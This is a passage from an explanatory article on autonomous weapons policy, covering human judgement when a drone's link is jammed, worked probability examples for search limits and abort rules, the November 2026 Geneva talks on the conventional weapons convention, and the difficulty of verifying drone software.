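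Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days left enough time to study the risk to American troops, and how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident, to make an allied country close its bases or airspace to US forces. From 2026 on, a weapon that takes several years to develop may face several versions of the rule before it enters service.

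### Human judgement without a link

If jamming stops a person's approval from reaching a drone, a rule that a person must approve each strike can't be met, but a rule requiring human judgement still can. The person can make the judgement earlier, or the drone can stop when it loses contact, though both options have drawbacks.

A person can decide before launch what to strike. That decision usually stays valid for a bridge or a fuel tank, although people may have arrived there since, but it goes out of date for a vehicle, which can move. Suppose trucks stay at one spot for two hours on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. After a ten-minute flight, 92 percent would still be there, but after a two-hour flight only 37 percent would. If the truck had left, the drone would strike an empty field or whatever had taken the truck's place.

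Limiting the area and time of a search reduces what can go wrong without requiring contact. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended such limits since 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The limits work by reducing the number of civilians the drone encounters. Suppose a search area contains 4 civilian vehicles and another 30 drive through every hour, and the software mistakes 2 percent of them for military ones. If the drone examines every vehicle and finds no real target, the chance of at least one false match is

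1 − 0.98ⁿ

where n is the number of vehicles. A ten-minute search takes in 9 vehicles, which gives a chance of about 17 percent. Over an hour there are 34, and the chance is about 50 percent. Six times the search produces three times the risk here, but even the short search may be unacceptable on that road. On a closed airfield n might be zero. The person who sets the limits therefore needs recent information about who is inside them.

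The strictest rule is to abort whenever contact fails. It preserves a person's final say, but it also lets an enemy stop the attack with a jammer. Suppose a guided drone hits its target 75 percent of the time if it may continue after losing contact, and jamming breaks the link on 7 approaches out of 10. With an abort rule, the success rate falls to 22.5 percent, so a unit needs an average of 4.4 drones for each target instead of 1.3. Small attack drones often can't be recovered for reuse, and one that aborts still has to come down somewhere safe. An army at war therefore has a strong incentive to switch the rule off.

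One compromise is to let a drone that loses its link continue its attack only for a set time after a person last saw the target. At 20 metres per second, a 15-second limit would let the drone complete the attack if the link failed within 300 metres of the target. A cable would make losing the link less likely. An army that required human approval until the end of an attack would therefore have more reason to pay for cables, relays and better radios, so a rule can influence which technology engineers develop.

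### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to review it. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states that opposed the mandate.

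The delegates agreed that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The ICRC (2026) had published a working paper in August on what a binding instrument should contain.

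The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia held that existing law covers autonomous weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 governments as supporting a legally binding instrument or open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

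Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours have left it since the invasion of Ukraine. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence manufacturers and allies but would not bind countries that stayed out.

Any agreement would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it will abort or continue when its link fails. On the free PX4 autopilot, that response is a setting the operator chooses. A military drone with target recognition could pass an inspection with software that requires human approval before an attack, and its owners could later remove that requirement with an update.
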